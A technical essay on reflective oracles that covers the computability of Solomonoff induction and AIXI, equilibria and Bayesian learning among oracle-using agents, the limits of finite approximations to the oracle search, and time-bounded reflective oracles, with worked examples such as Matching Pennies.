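M is lower semicomputable, but its forecast that a 1 follows x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that these ratios are limit computable and neither lower nor upper semicomputable. The best predictor of computable measures is therefore harder to compute than the measures it predicts.

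M also loses probability, because some programs stop producing output. Leike and Hutter show that, for some choices of the universal machine, removing those programs leaves a mixture that is not even limit computable. Their proof uses a Π2 property, "for all k there is an i such that R(n, k, i)", that no limit computation can decide. For each n, they include a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then prints another zero each time it finds an i for the next k. This program prints forever exactly when n has the property. Its contribution to the mixture therefore shows whether n has the property, so the mixture can't be limit computable. Solomonoff's remedy is to rescale the probabilities of the next bits so that they sum to 1, and the result is still limit computable.

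The reflective mixture ζ and M's forecasts are both in Δ2, so ζ is no easier to compute by this scale. The difference is that ζ belongs to the class it dominates, so further hypotheses can include its forecasts, and ζ dominates those hypotheses too.

Adding an ordinary oracle does not achieve this. As Kusum points out, the forecasts of the best predictor for hypotheses that use a deterministic oracle A are only limit computable with A, and a stronger oracle moves this gap up one level. This is because, if A could compute the forecasts, a program with A could build the adversarial sequence, on which the predictor does badly, and that sequence would be one of the hypotheses.

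With a reflective oracle, the adversary can still query the oracle about the predictor, but this results in a tie (a derivation made in the text). Let D be a machine that queries O about Q at p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. D always halts, so it is in the class and has some weight c. If ζ's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2, D outputs 0 with certainty, and if it is below 1/2, 1 with certainty. D's output can be random only if the forecast is exactly 1/2.

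In every case, ζ gives D's next bit a probability of at most 1/2. So any t-bit string x that D can produce has ζ(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵗ, and by dominance D produces x with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ/c. D's first t bits therefore have at least t − log₂(1/c) bits of entropy. Each step adds at most one bit of entropy, and adds none unless ζ's forecast is exactly 1/2. So the expected number of steps at which the forecast differs from 1/2 is at most log₂(1/c), however long D runs. If D has weight 2⁻³⁰, for example, the forecast differs from 1/2 at no more than 30 steps on average.

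### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum uses this closure to study rules that cover only part of a sequence. For example, every even bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed such a sequence, using M's own predictions to choose the odd bits, and showed that M never fully learns the rule. At infinitely many even positions, M's probability for the correct bit is below some fixed number less than 1.

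The reflective mixture learns every computable rule of this kind. Kusum compares ζ with a hypothesis h that follows the rule wherever the rule makes a prediction and uses ζ's forecasts everywhere else. A machine with O can compute h, so h is in the class and has some weight c. On a sequence that obeys the rule, h and ζ differ only at the positions the rule covers, where h gives the correct bit probability 1. The product of ζ's probabilities for the correct bits at these positions therefore never falls below c, so the probabilities converge to 1. If c is 2⁻²⁰, ζ can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at no more than 20 of these positions. The same argument fails for M because its forecasts are not lower semicomputable, so a hypothesis that uses them may lie outside the class M dominates.

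Rules may also give only computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit. Let dₜ be the distance from ζ's forecast at step t to the permitted interval. Kusum proves that under every measure that satisfies the bounds, the expected value of Σ dₜ² is at most (K + C)(ln 2)/2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. If K + C is 100, this limit is about 34.7, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. The guarantee is weak for short sequences, but it holds for infinite ones and requires no assumption about how the rest of the data arises. The result also covers rules that specify an exact probability for some bits, since the two bounds can be equal. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether normalized Solomonoff induction learns such rules, and that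 question remains open.

A similar comparison shows that ζ is calibrated on every individual sequence. For example, if ζ makes infinitely many forecasts near 70%, the frequency of 1s after those forecasts approaches their average, with less weight on forecasts near the edge of the chosen range. Otherwise, a hypothesis that shifted those forecasts slightly up or down would eventually outperform ζ by more than dominance allows.

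These results use the fact that everything computable from ζ's forecasts is in the class. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee the converse, that every member of the class is computable from ζ's forecasts. Kusum shows that, for any predictor that gives every string a positive probability, there is a measure that stays within a factor of 2 of it on every string, but that no program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. The measure encodes an uncomputable sequence by slightly changing the odds at the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on. Kusum leaves open whether such a measure can belong to the reflective class and whether the converse holds for ζ.

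Kusum does construct another dominating predictor for which the converse holds. This predictor stores probabilities at the same histories 0, 10, 110 and so on, each assigned to a pair of a machine T and a history x. If the completion of T gives probability p to a 1 after x, the new predictor forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3 at the history assigned to T and x. Everywhere else, it copies ζ. For example, p = 0.6 is stored as the forecast 8/15, and we can recover it as 3 · 8/15 − 1 = 0.6.

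Each storage history consists of ones followed by the first zero, so a sequence passes through at most one of them, and the change affects at most one forecast on any sequence. The stored forecasts lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so the new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that ζ gives it, and it still dominates the class. Its forecasts compute exactly the reflective class. But recovering a hypothesis may require forecasts for histories that never occur.

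The new predictor's forecasts contain the whole oracle O, as derived in the text, because the stored probabilities include those of the machines that submit a query and output O's answer. Any list of approximations to the forecasts therefore determines O to any precision and has PA degree.

### Choosing an action with one query

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what happens next through its outputs. At each step it takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A fixed discount gives later rewards less weight. The value V(a) of an action a is the expected discounted reward from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

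If the environment is in the reflective class, a machine with O can compute these values to any precision by working backwards through all possible histories up to some depth and ignoring later rewards. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, ignoring rewards beyond the next 10 steps changes a value by at most 2⁻¹⁰.

Computing the values is not enough to choose the best action, because computing them to finite precision can never confirm that two are equal. Leike and colleagues solve this by querying O at p = 1/2 about a machine T that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2, where a and b are the actions being compared. The agent takes a if the answer is 1 and b if it is 0. If V(a) = 0.7 and V(b) = 0.4, T outputs 1 with probability 0.65, so O must answer 1. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and O may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.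 With more than two actions, the agent compares each one in turn with the best so far.

The probability that the agent takes a is the probability that O answers 1 to this query, so it is limit computable.

A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but Leike and colleagues remark, without proof, that it is typically not reflective-oracle-computable. An environment derived in the text shows why. It first outputs a number n, one symbol at a time, with every n possible. It then samples an action from the completion of the n-th machine on the same history. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its next action differs from the sampled one, and 0 otherwise.

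Suppose a machine T_m with O computes a deterministic policy. When the environment announces m, the policy always takes the sampled action and receives 0, although the other action would yield 1, so the policy is not optimal. The one-query policy is also the completion of some machine, but it is optimal because it takes each action with probability 1/2 when the environment announces that machine's number. If it favored one action, the other would have a higher value, and the query would make the agent take it.

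Leike and Hutter argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because it would otherwise be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI acts optimally for a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable environments. Some of these environments may stop responding, so value can be defined in two ways. Hutter's original iterative definition counts rewards only if the environment never stops, while the recursive definition counts them as they arrive. The table shows Leike and Hutter's results for an infinite discounted future, with the reflective case added. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible.

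| Agent and environment | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| Known lower semicomputable environment, recursive value | Δ3, sometimes not Δ2 | Δ2, sometimes not Δ1 |
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ4, not Δ2 | Δ3, not Δ2 |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3, not Δ1 | Δ2, not Δ1 |
| Any environment in the reflective class of a limit computable O | Δ2, with randomized ties | Δ2 |

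The negative results for AIXI hold for specific universal machines. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but the table supports this only for the iterative definition. For the recursive definition, they prove that an optimal policy is in Δ3 and is not computable, which leaves open whether it is limit computable (Δ2).

Ties do not matter if an ε-optimal policy is enough, because an agent with a halting oracle can compute the values to within ε/2 and choose the action with the highest estimate. The reflective oracle gives exact optimality at the same level of computability, provided the agent may randomize. The distinction between iterative and recursive value also disappears, because completed environments never stop.

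Reflective oracles also help with agents that are uncertain about their own future behavior. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, chooses each action assuming that its later actions will follow a learned model of itself. Their convergence argument assumes that this model includes the agent's actual policy as a hypothesis, but they don't construct a class of policies that satisfies this assumption. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class, since the agent can again choose its action by querying the oracle about the difference in value.

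### Equilibria in known games

In a multiplayer game, each player's environment consists of the game and the other players. If the game is computable and all players use the same oracle O, this environment is in the reflective class. Leike and colleagues prove that such a game has reflective-oracle-computable strategies that are optimal against one another. Since O is limit computable, so are the strategies.

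The proof uses the recursion theorem to give each player's program the source code of all the players' programs. Each program builds a description of the environment its player faces and uses the query about the difference in value to choose a best response. It always halts because it gets the other players' action probabilities through O instead of simulating those players.

In one round of Matching Pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins if the choices match, so heads wins with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b. The query machine outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b, so the first player asks whether b is above 1/2. The second player similarly asks whether 1 − a is above 1/2. If b were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads and the second would always choose tails, so b would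 be 0, a contradiction. Assuming b is below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so b = 1/2. The same reasoning gives a = 1/2.

The strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response after every history, including histories the players never reach. The theorem requires that the game and the discount be computable and that the players know the game and each other's strategies.

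### Learning to play

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who have to learn each other's strategies in an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. Their theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others use. This condition is hard to meet because a best response to a class of strategies usually falls outside the class, just as M's forecasts are not among the measures it predicts.

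The reflective class contains both the mixture ζ and a best response to it. Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold when each player uses ζ as its beliefs about every other player. The players must know the payoffs, observe each other's actions, and share an oracle. They need not know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper said they must.

Impossibility theorems by John Nachbar had suggested that no such class could exist. One of his assumptions is that for every randomized strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries O about the t-th machine and takes the opposite of the action O indicates. If the t-th machine is deterministic,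 it takes an action at step t that this strategy never takes at that step.

If the players don't know which game they are playing, Bayesian learning can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play Matching Pennies repeatedly without knowing it. The first plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always playing heads. But each player's prior gives a high probability to environments in which any departure from the current pattern leads to zero reward forever. As a result, neither player experiments or discovers the mistake.

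An agent that uses Thompson sampling experiments enough that, in expectation, the gap between its value and the best possible value converges to 0 in every environment in the reflective class. The agent samples one environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over a long enough period, and then samples again. Leike and colleagues derive their main convergence theorem from this result. There are limit computable strategies, the same ones for every computable game, such that for every ε > 0 the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response converges to 1. The players need not know at the start that there are other players.

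Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to sum to 1 and be computable with O. The weights 2⁻ⁿ meet this condition, but Solomonoff's do not. A footnote in the 2016 paper says it is unimportant that Solomonoff's weights sum to less than 1. This is true for the Bayesian mixture, because completion restores the missing probability. But Thompson sampling has to draw a specific environment, and the chance that it draws none equals the missing probability. Wyeth and colleagues consider using O to complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not sum to 1.

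The learned equilibrium is weaker than the one in known games. The players learn only about histories that occur, so they may respond badly to situations they never reach. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the environment is unknown. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It applies to the limiting strategies, so the guarantee may not hold for a player who acts on a current guess at O.

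## What a finite stage of the approximation guarantees

In their 2016 abstract, Leike and colleagues state that a computer can approximate their results arbitrarily closely, and Wyeth and colleagues make the same claim about their extended version of the paper. The claim rests on limit computability, and it is true in one sense. For any finite list of queries and any margin of error, the search for a reflective oracle eventually reaches a point after which its answers stay within that margin.

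The halting problem meets the same standard, since an algorithm can guess that no program halts, then correct its guess about each program it sees halt. This doesn't make the halting problem any easier to solve, because nothing indicates when the guesses have become right.

Approximating something arbitrarily closely usually means that we can choose an error bound and get an answer within it, as with the digits of π. No algorithm can do that for a reflective oracle. The papers' definitions are worded more carefully than their abstracts. Wyeth and colleagues, for example, define limit computability as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

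There are three things we might want from a finite run of the search:

- a table of answers that is consistent on the first k queries, which a program can always find;
- a table that is close to a true reflective oracle, which a consistent table may not be;
- eventual convergence to a reflective oracle, which the search achieves without ever indicating that it has come close.

### What a consistent table is good for

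For any k, a program can test the tables at level k one by one until one passes. At least one table passes, because the rounding of any reflective oracle does. The program therefore always finishes, although at k = 10 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible tables.

Passing the test is useful when the machines involved are short. One example, derived in the text, is a single round of Matching Pennies, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first player wants to match, so their program T₁ queries the oracle about T₂ at p = 1/2 and outputs the answer. The second player's program T₂ queries the oracle about T₁ at p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite. Suppose that both programs finish within k steps and that their queries are on the list. Let v₁ and v₂ be the table's entries for the queries about T₁ and T₂.

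If v₂ is above 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, then T₁ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 in the test, so v₁ must be 1. T₂ then outputs 0 with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so v₂ must be 0, which is a contradiction. If v₂ is below 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, then v₁ must be 0 and v₂ must be 1 by the same reasoning, which is also a contradiction. So v₂ is within 2⁻ᵏ of 1/2, and a similar argument shows that v₁ is too.

Players who use these entries therefore play almost exactly the equilibrium. At k = 20, an opponent who knew the entries could win at most about 50.0001% of the rounds. This is true of every table that passes, whether or not it is close to a reflective oracle on its other queries.

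### Consistent tables that are wrong

A table at level k is live if it starts an infinite sequence of passing tables, each extending the one before. Otherwise it is a dead end. Every entry of a live table is within 2⁻ᵏ of the answer of some reflective oracle, but this is not guaranteed for a dead end.

The earlier machine S counts to N and then outputs 1. If N = 1,000, the test at level 10 allows the entry 0 for the query whether S outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. Every reflective oracle answers this query with 1, so the entry is off by the largest possible amount.

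Requiring consistency can also spread the error to other entries. Suppose a short machine R queries the oracle about S and outputs the answer. If the entry for S is 0, R outputs 0 in the test, so the entry for R must also be 0. Any other short machine that relies on R gets a matching wrong entry. These entries are all consistent with S not outputting 1, so comparing them with one another will not reveal the mistake.

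Comparing it with other tables can help determine the answer to a query (a derivation made in the text). The rounding of every reflective oracle passes the test, so if all passing tables at some level have nearly the same entry for a query, every reflective oracle must give nearly that answer. For example, every passing table at level 1,000 that lists the query about S has the entry 1, which settles the answer. The answer to the liar's query is also settled, because all passing entries for it are within 2⁻ᵏ of 1/2 once the liar has time to finish.

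Whenever all reflective oracles agree on a query, a program can eventually confirm the answer to any precision. Otherwise, passing tables at higher and higher levels would keep disagreeing with the common answer by some fixed margin. Some sequence of these tables would converge to an oracle that also disagrees, and this oracle would be reflective for the same reason that the search's limit is. That contradicts the assumption that all reflective oracles agree.

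If reflective oracles disagree on a query, the passing tables keep disagreeing about it however long S runs, so no answer is ever confirmed and an agent that waits for agreement will wait forever. An agent that doesn't wait has to pick one of the tables, and that table may not extend to a reflective oracle.

### No computable bound on dead ends

It would be enough to know how far dead ends can be extended. There are finitely many tables at level k, and each dead end has passing extensions only up to some last level. So there is a level h(k) at which no dead end from level k has a passing extension. But no computable function is an upper bound on h, by the arguments below.

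No computable function b satisfies b(k) ≥ h(k) for every k. If one did, a program could keep, at each level k, a passing extension that starts a line of passing tables reaching level b(k). Every table it kept would be live, so it would never have to backtrack and would compute a reflective oracle, which is impossible. A computable bound on the time of the search's last change would also make a reflective oracle computable, so no such bound exists either.

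A more direct argument shows how large h must be. Let e be any program, and let S now be a machine that runs e and outputs 1 if e halts. Let j be the position of the query (S, ε, 1/2) in the list. Suppose e halts and S takes N > j steps to output 1.

There is a line of passing tables up to level N − 1 in which the entry for this query is 0. We can prove this with the finite-dimensional argument about shortened runs from the discussion of the 2016 search, which still works with this one entry fixed at 0 because S outputs nothing in fewer than N steps. But at level N the entry must be 1, and an entry that is 0 at level j can never rise to 1. The table at level j on this line is therefore a dead end that survives to level N − 1, so h(j) is at least N.

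Any upper bound b on h would then let us solve the halting problem. To decide whether e halts, we would find j and run e for max(b(j), j) steps. If e had not halted by then, it never would. Conversely, a halting oracle can compute h by identifying the dead ends at each level and following each one until it dies.

Knowing how long to wait before trusting a table is exactly as hard as the halting problem. Producing a line of live tables is easier, because any PA degree is enough.

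### How much rounding costs

The rounding error, unlike the error from dead ends, has a simple bound (also derived in the text). When a machine runs with a table at level k, rounding lowers the probability of each of an oracle call's two answers by at most 2⁻ᵏ. Each call therefore stops the run without an output with probability at most 2 · 2⁻ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ. If the machine finishes within k steps and makes at most m calls, all to the first k queries, its output probability falls by at most m · 2¹⁻ᵏ. For m = 5 and k = 10, this is 10/1,024, or about 1%.

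On a live table, this bound limits the error in the machine's output probabilities. Suppose a machine makes five calls at level 10 and outputs 1 with probability 0.70 in the test. It loses at most 0.01 of the probability, so it outputs 0 with probability at least 0.29. Both figures are lower bounds on the probabilities under the reflective oracle that the table approximates, so with that oracle the machine outputs 1 with probability between 0.70 and 0.71.

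To keep the loss below some ε, it is enough to choose k greater than 1 + log₂(m/ε), provided the machine stays within the limits on steps and queries. In practice those limits matter much more than the precision. No realistic machine could write out five queries in ten steps, and by the time k is large enough for it to finish, the rounding error is negligible:

| Level k | Greatest loss for 5 calls | Number of possible tables |
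|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0098 | about 10³⁰ |
| 20 | 0.0000095 | about 10¹²⁰ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

The same bound holds on a dead end, but it gives no information about accuracy. The machine R makes only one call, so it loses almost no probability. If the entry for S is wrongly 0, R outputs 0 almost every time, although with any reflective oracle it would always output 1.

### An agent that works to a schedule

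By the convergence theorem for learning players, certain limit computable strategies approach best responses in every computable game. An actual agent would have to act on a finite stage of the approximation, but it could try to do equally well by using later and later stages as the game goes on.

Suppose that at time t the agent runs the search for k(t) steps, where k is a computable function such as k(t) = 2ᵗ. It then runs its strategy program for at most k(t) steps, using the current table in place of the oracle. If the run ends without an action, the agent takes a fixed default action. Each calculation is finite, so a program can compute the agent's exact action probabilities from the history. The agent's policy is therefore computable, however fast k grows.

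Choosing the stage at random doesn't change this if the choice is made by a program that halts with probability 1, because the output probabilities of such a program are computable.

No computable policy satisfies the convergence theorem (this argument is derived in the text). Let π be a computable policy with two actions, a and b. In each round, the following game works out the probability that π takes a:

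1. It computes an estimate r of this probability, with an error of at most 0.05.
2. If r is above 1/2, it pays 1 for b and 0 for a.
3. Otherwise, it pays 1 for a and 0 for b.

If r is above 1/2, π takes a with probability at least 0.45, so it takes the rewarded action b with probability at most 0.55. If r is at most 1/2, π takes the rewarded action a with probability at most 0.55. So π's expected reward is at most 0.55 in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A player who computes r and takes the rewarded action gets a reward of 1 in every round.

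The game is computable because π is. After every history, π falls short of the best possible value by at least 0.45, so it is never an ε-best response when ε is below 0.45. The game can include other players whose actions have no effect, so the result applies for any number of players. We therefore can't replace "limit computable" with "computable" in the theorem.

The gap can be much wider with more actions. With ten actions, suppose the game estimates each probability to within 0.01 and rewards only the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate is at most 0.11, so π takes the rewarded action with probability at most 0.12.

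A different agent may do well in the game built against π. For example, the theorem's limiting strategies learn to collect almost the full reward because the game is computable. An agent with a faster schedule might also do well, but its policy is computable too, so another game can be built in which it does badly. Each of these games needs more computing time than the agent it is built against, because it has to reproduce that agent's calculation and account for all of its possible random choices.

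A game that uses a reflective oracle can't do the same to a player who responds optimally with the same oracle. If the game queries the oracle in a single round for the player's more likely action and rewards the other one, both actions have an average reward of 1/2, as in Matching Pennies.

### Good play for a fixed number of rounds

The claim about approximation holds for agents over a fixed number of rounds. For example, suppose a limiting strategy and a finite-stage version of it have action probabilities that differ by at most 0.0001 after every history in the first 100 rounds. In a game with two actions, we can couple their random choices so that both take the same actions in all 100 rounds with probability at least 99%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their expected average rewards over these rounds differ by at most 0.01.

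There are only finitely many histories of up to 100 rounds, so this holds from some stage onward. The same is true for any number of rounds and any accuracy. But no computable function gives such a stage for every choice of rounds and accuracy. If one did, a program could use it to compute the limiting strategy's action probabilities to any precision. The strategy would then be computable, so it would fail in the game from the previous subsection, contradicting the convergence theorem.

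The guarantee also depends on whether we extend only the agent's computation or the game's as well. If we fix a game and let the agent's stage grow, its play over any fixed number of rounds approaches that of the limiting strategy, which eventually learns to do well. But if the game can always compute the agent's current policy, the expected payoff of an agent with two actions may never exceed 0.55 a round.

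This is an example of a general problem that Wyeth raises in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) about agents that are part of their environment. We can try to define ideal behavior as the limit of increasing computing power, but the limit may depend on how quickly the agent's computing power grows compared with the environment's.

### When agents have different oracles

So far we have assumed that every player's search finds the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues require this in their results on games, but agents that search separately may find different oracles, even if each search works perfectly. The following example is derived in the text.

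Two drivers approach each other, and each has to choose their own left or right side of the road. They each get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each driver's program asks the oracle whether the other driver is more likely to choose left, then chooses left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. There are three consistent outcomes: both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random with equal probability.

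Suppose the first driver's software uses 1 for left and 0 for right, its list starts with the two queries about these programs, and its search tries smaller values first. At level 2, it tries the table with 0 for both queries. The two programs query the oracle only about each other, so these answers extend to a full reflective oracle and the table is live.

Once the search reaches a live table, it never leaves that table. The two entries can rise by at most 1/4 in total at later levels, so they stay below 1/2. Since the limit is reflective, it must then answer 0 to both queries. The first driver therefore chooses right and expects the other to do the same.

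The second driver's software runs the same search but uses 1 for right and 0 for left. It also settles on 0 for both queries, so the second driver chooses left. Both oracles are reflective and both tables are live, yet the drivers choose different sides. Running the searches longer will never correct this, because neither search contains an error.

Agents that use the same list and the same search rule converge to the same oracle, but they may disagree at finite stages. Suppose the drivers have agreed to choose left if a certain long-running machine outputs 1, and right otherwise. If one driver's search has found that the machine outputs 1 while the other's is still on a branch it will later abandon, they choose different sides. This disagreement is temporary, but no computable function of the machine bounds how long it might last.

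Learning can make up for some differences between oracles. Every reflective class contains all computable measures, so a player's beliefs give positive probability to any computable strategy, whichever oracle the player uses. If one driver always chooses left, the other can learn this. But if a player's strategy depends on its own oracle's answers, it may lie outside the other player's class. The theorem about learning in repeated games then doesn't apply, because the other player's beliefs may lack a grain of truth.

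Wyeth and colleagues discuss whether the assumption could describe people. They point out that we should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as we do. Since that power is limited, reasoning about one another's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. They think the existence of limit computable oracles is enough to make this "at least distantly plausible", but they find it hard to justify assuming that everyone would use the same oracle.

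Wyeth and colleagues' main defence concerns a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, and such an agent can reasonably use one oracle for both tasks. The environment doesn't have to use the oracle, and they expect the convergence results to hold as long as the environment belongs to the reflective class. This avoids the need for agents to coordinate, but it doesn't cover an environment that contains another agent whose strategy depends on a different oracle. Such an environment may not belong to the class.

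They also suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. The example of the drivers gives this some support, because the drivers could solve their problem by agreeing in advance on one list of queries, one coding of the actions and one search rule. Programs from the same developer might share all of these automatically. Strangers would have to agree without using the oracle, because their oracles may disagree about what the agreement is.

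Even a shared oracle may be a poor choice for the agents that share it. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, including equilibria that are bad for every player. Wyeth suggests that agents playing against copies of themselves would probably want a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but had not yet studied the idea. The search does not favor such an oracle, since it only checks consistency and takes the first line of tables that remains consistent.

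In the same post, Wyeth accepts that computability with a reflective oracle is not realistic and that the theory will eventually have to move beyond it, but still considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence. In the more recent *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agents are part of the universe they predict, and they also all get their forecasts by querying the same oracle.

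## Time-bounded reflective oracles

A program can compute a reflective oracle exactly if the oracle only has to be right about machines that finish within a fixed time. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* (2018), a short forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, sketches such an oracle, with theorems that took about two hours to work out. GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum, dates the post 6 June 2018, but MIRI's *May 2018 Newsletter* had already listed it on 31 May.

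### Why a simple time limit fails

Diffractor shows that the obvious approach, letting a machine's input n also set its time limit, restricts the oracle far less than it seems to. Under this approach, the oracle must be right about T on input n whenever T finishes within, say, n² steps.

Let A be a program that runs for an enormous number of steps and then outputs a bit. On input n, a machine E does the following:

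1. It simulates A for n steps. If A stops, E outputs A's bit.
2. Otherwise, it queries the oracle about whether E outputs 1 on input 2ⁿ, and outputs the answer.

Simulating n steps takes time proportional to n log n, and E can write down 2ⁿ quickly because it has only n + 1 binary digits. So for large enough n, E finishes within n² steps, and the oracle's answers about E must be correct. But each query gives the next copy of E exponentially more time. Starting from n = 16, the next input is 65,536, and the one after that has 19,729 decimal digits.

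If A ever stops, some copy of E has enough time to run A until it stops. That copy outputs A's bit, so the oracle must return that bit with certainty to the copy before it, which then outputs the same bit. This repeats for each earlier copy, back to the first. The oracle's answer about the first copy is therefore A's output, however long A takes to stop.

So no algorithm computes the oracle (derived in the text). For each program A, we query the oracle about the first copy of E at p = 1/2. The answers separate the programs that output 1 from those that output 0, which requires a PA degree. An oracle with such a time limit is therefore no easier to compute than one without a limit.

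### Limits along every chain of queries

Diffractor fixes this by preventing machines from increasing the allowance. If a machine starts with allowance n, its queries can only give other machines an allowance of n or less, and the same rule applies to the queries those machines make. An allowance of n limits both running time and query length to f(n), where f is a fixed increasing function. If a machine breaks these rules, the oracle can answer anything about it. E breaks them with its first query, because 2ⁿ is greater than n.

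For a given n, the limit is a number C = f(n). *Bounded Oracle Induction* (2018), a follow-up by Diffractor, states the requirement more clearly. The oracle has to be right about a machine only if the machine stays within the limit and queries the oracle only about machines with the same limit. It may answer at random about any other machine.

The rest of this section uses a slightly stronger definition that is easier to work with. We cut off every run after C steps, treat cut-off runs as having no output, and apply the two usual reflectivity conditions to the resulting output probabilities for every query of length at most C. This changes nothing for machines that obey Diffractor's rules, because none of their runs are cut off.

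A comment on *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* objects that the existence proof is not rigorous, though the commenter expects it to work. The post argues only that there are finitely many queries of length f(n), so the machines form a finite set and an equilibrium exists. The finite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, used earlier to show that passing tables exist at every level, supplies the missing step. A machine that runs for at most C steps can only make queries of length at most C, so its output probabilities depend continuously on finitely many table entries, and the theorem applies.

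The chain rule also lets us build the oracle one allowance at a time (derived in the text). We first fix the answers for allowance 1, which depend on nothing else, then find and fix the answers for allowance 2, and so on. Later answers never affect earlier ones, so this process never backtracks, unlike the 2016 search.

### Solving for the answers

Diffractor describes these oracles as "explicitly computable" without giving an algorithm. The following one is derived in the text.

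Let vᵢ be the unknown probability that the oracle answers 1 to the i-th query. Each run of a machine has a probability that is a product. Every coin flip contributes a factor of 1/2, and every call to the i-th query contributes vᵢ if the answer is 1 or 1 − vᵢ if it is 0. Adding up the runs that output 1 gives a polynomial Pᵢ in the unknowns, and adding up the runs that output 0 gives a polynomial Qᵢ. If the threshold in the query is pᵢ, the reflectivity conditions become:

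- Pᵢ ≤ pᵢ or vᵢ = 1;
- Qᵢ ≤ 1 − pᵢ or vᵢ = 0.

Every vᵢ must also lie between 0 and 1. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that this system has a solution. To choose one, we take the smallest v₁ that occurs in any solution, then the smallest v₂ that occurs together with that v₁, and so on. These minimums exist because the solutions form a closed set. Tarski's algorithm, real quantifier elimination, decides whether any finite system of this kind has a real solution. We can therefore find each minimum to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval and using the algorithm to decide which half contains it.

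Agents that list the queries in the same order and use this rule get the same oracle immediately. This avoids the problem in the earlier example, where two drivers who ran the same unlimited search could disagree for an unpredictable length of time.

One example is a version of Matching Pennies with unequal stakes. The second player pays the first player 3 pennies if both show heads, 1 penny if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. Heads earns the first player 3b pennies on average and tails earns 1 − b, so heads is better when b is above 1/4. For the second player, heads costs 3a on average and tails costs 1 − a, so heads is better when a is below 1/4.

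The first player's machine T₁ therefore queries the oracle about T₂ at p = 1/4 and outputs the answer, with 1 for heads. The second player's machine T₂ queries the oracle about T₁ at p = 1/4 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let v₁ and v₂ be the entries for the queries about T₁ and T₂. Then T₁ outputs 1 with probability v₂, and T₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − v₁. The four conditions are:

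- v₂ ≤ 1/4 or v₁ = 1;
- v₂ ≥ 1/4 or v₁ = 0;
- v₁ ≥ 3/4 or v₂ = 1;
- v₁ ≤ 3/4 or v₂ = 0.

If v₁ = 1, the fourth condition requires v₂ = 0, which violates the second. If v₁ = 0, the third requires v₂ = 1, which violates the first. So v₁ is neither 0 nor 1, and the first two conditions give v₂ = 1/4. The last two then give v₁ = 3/4. Both players show heads with probability 1/4, and the first player earns 3/4 of a penny on average from either choice.

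Each machine needs time to write the other's code into its query. Suppose each takes 1,000 steps. If C is 1,000 or more, every time-bounded oracle gives the answers above. If C is 500, both runs are cut off, all four polynomials are 0, and any answers are acceptable. The oracle could then answer 1 to both queries. The first player would then always show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would earn nothing.

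Some entries are irrational. Suppose a machine makes the same query about itself at p = 1/2 twice, and outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − v², where v is the entry for this query. By the same reasoning as for the liar, this probability must be exactly 1/2, so v = 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A table of fractions therefore can't be exactly right about this machine, but a program can compute v to any precision.

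### What the oracle can decide

Diffractor proves two theorems about the power of these oracles. Any problem that can be solved with f(n) memory can be solved in time c · f(n), for some constant c, with an oracle whose limit is c · f(n). The same is true of any problem that can be solved in time f(n) by a nondeterministic computation, which succeeds if at least one sequence of choices leads to success.

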